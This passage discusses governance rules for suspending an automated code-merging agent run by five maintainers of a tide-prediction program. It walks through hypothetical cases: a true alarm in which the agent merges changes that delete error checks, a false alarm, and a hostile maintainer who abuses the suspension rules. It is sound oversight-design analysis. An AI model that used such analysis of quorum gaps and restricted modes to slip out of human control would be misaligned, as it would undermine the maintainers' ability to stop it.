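Sometimes too few people vote to reach the quorum for ratifying or lifting a suspension. Restarting the agent by default could then put a harmful agent back to work, but keeping it off would let a hostile maintainer's suspension stand without the group's approval. Ackerman criticised Poland's constitution for ending an emergency after one extension whatever the circumstances, because officials still facing a real danger would be tempted to break the law. Similarly, a maintainer who saw a harmful agent restart on schedule might be tempted to break the project's rules by changing the agent's password. The project can instead restart the agent with narrower permissions.

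### Five maintainers and an agent that merges code

Suppose five volunteers maintain a program that predicts tides. Ana lives in Lisbon, Ben in Vancouver, Chen in Taipei, Dina in Cairo and Emil in Warsaw. Emil runs an agent that checks proposed changes to the code and merges one every ten minutes, meaning that it adds the change to the program. The maintainers adopt this rule:

1. Any maintainer can suspend the agent alone. The project's server then refuses its merges and publishes the maintainer's name and the time. The maintainer must post a reason within an hour.
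2. Until the case is decided, that maintainer can't suspend any other agent alone.
3. The judges are the three maintainers who neither ordered the suspension nor run the agent. Any two of them can confirm it or lift it.
4. If no two judges agree within 24 hours, the agent restarts in a restricted mode. It can prepare changes, but a maintainer other than Emil must approve each merge.
5. A confirmed suspension lasts two weeks. Two judges can renew it once, and later renewals need all three. Without a renewal, the agent returns to restricted mode.
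6. Whoever ordered the suspension needs a colleague's agreement to suspend the same agent again within a week.
7. Removing the agent permanently takes three of the five votes, and removing a maintainer takes four.

In this example, the alarm is true. At 02:00 UTC on Tuesday, the agent begins merging changes that delete the program's error checks. A contributor reports it at 02:40, and the server alerts Chen, who is on duty. Chen suspends the agent at 02:50, after five bad merges, and posts the evidence by 03:30. Ben confirms at 04:00 and Dina at 06:00, so the suspension now lasts two weeks. If three maintainers had needed to agree first, the agent would have kept merging until 06:00 and made 24 bad merges.

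At 13:00 on Thursday of the following month, the program's tests start failing just after the agent has merged a change, so Ana suspends the agent. At 14:00 Dina finds that the tests are failing because the test server has run out of disk space, and she votes to lift the suspension. Ana reads Dina's note at 14:10 and agrees, but she can't vote on her own suspension. Ben gets up, checks the server and casts the second vote at 15:30. The false alarm has kept the agent off for two and a half hours and made 15 merges late. The agent could have been back 80 minutes sooner if Ana's change of mind had counted as one of the two votes.

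**A hostile maintainer.** Dina has quarrelled with Emil and knows that Ana and Chen will be away for the weekend. She suspends the agent at 18:00 on Friday and posts a vague reason about "suspicious merges" at 18:50. Ben finds nothing wrong and votes at 20:00 to lift the suspension, but nobody is there to cast a second vote. At 18:00 on Saturday the agent restarts in restricted mode, and Ben approves 30 merges by hand over the weekend. Ana returns at 08:00 on Monday and casts the second vote. By then the agent has been off for 24 hours and restricted for 38. It would have made 372 merges in those 62 hours, so 342 are late.

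The rule handles this case worst, because Dina could choose when to act. If each judge has an 80% chance of voting within a day, there is a 90% chance that at least two of the three will vote in that time. On a weekend when each judge has only a 40% chance, that falls to 35%. Rule 6 prevents Dina from acting alone again the following Friday, but not a month later.

Late merges are mostly a nuisance, but Dina could do more damage by protecting a harmful agent. Suppose Ben had voted to confirm the suspension after Tuesday's alarm, Dina had voted to lift it, and Ana had been away. After 24 hours the agent would have restarted in restricted mode, and Dina could have approved its bad changes one by one. Requiring two approvals for each merge while the judges are split would prevent this, but it would also have left Ben unable to approve anything on the weekend when he was the only honest maintainer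 available.

Even then, Dina could write bad code and merge it herself, because she is a maintainer. Only removing her would stop that, and removal takes four votes. All the others would have to agree, so a single ally could keep her in place.
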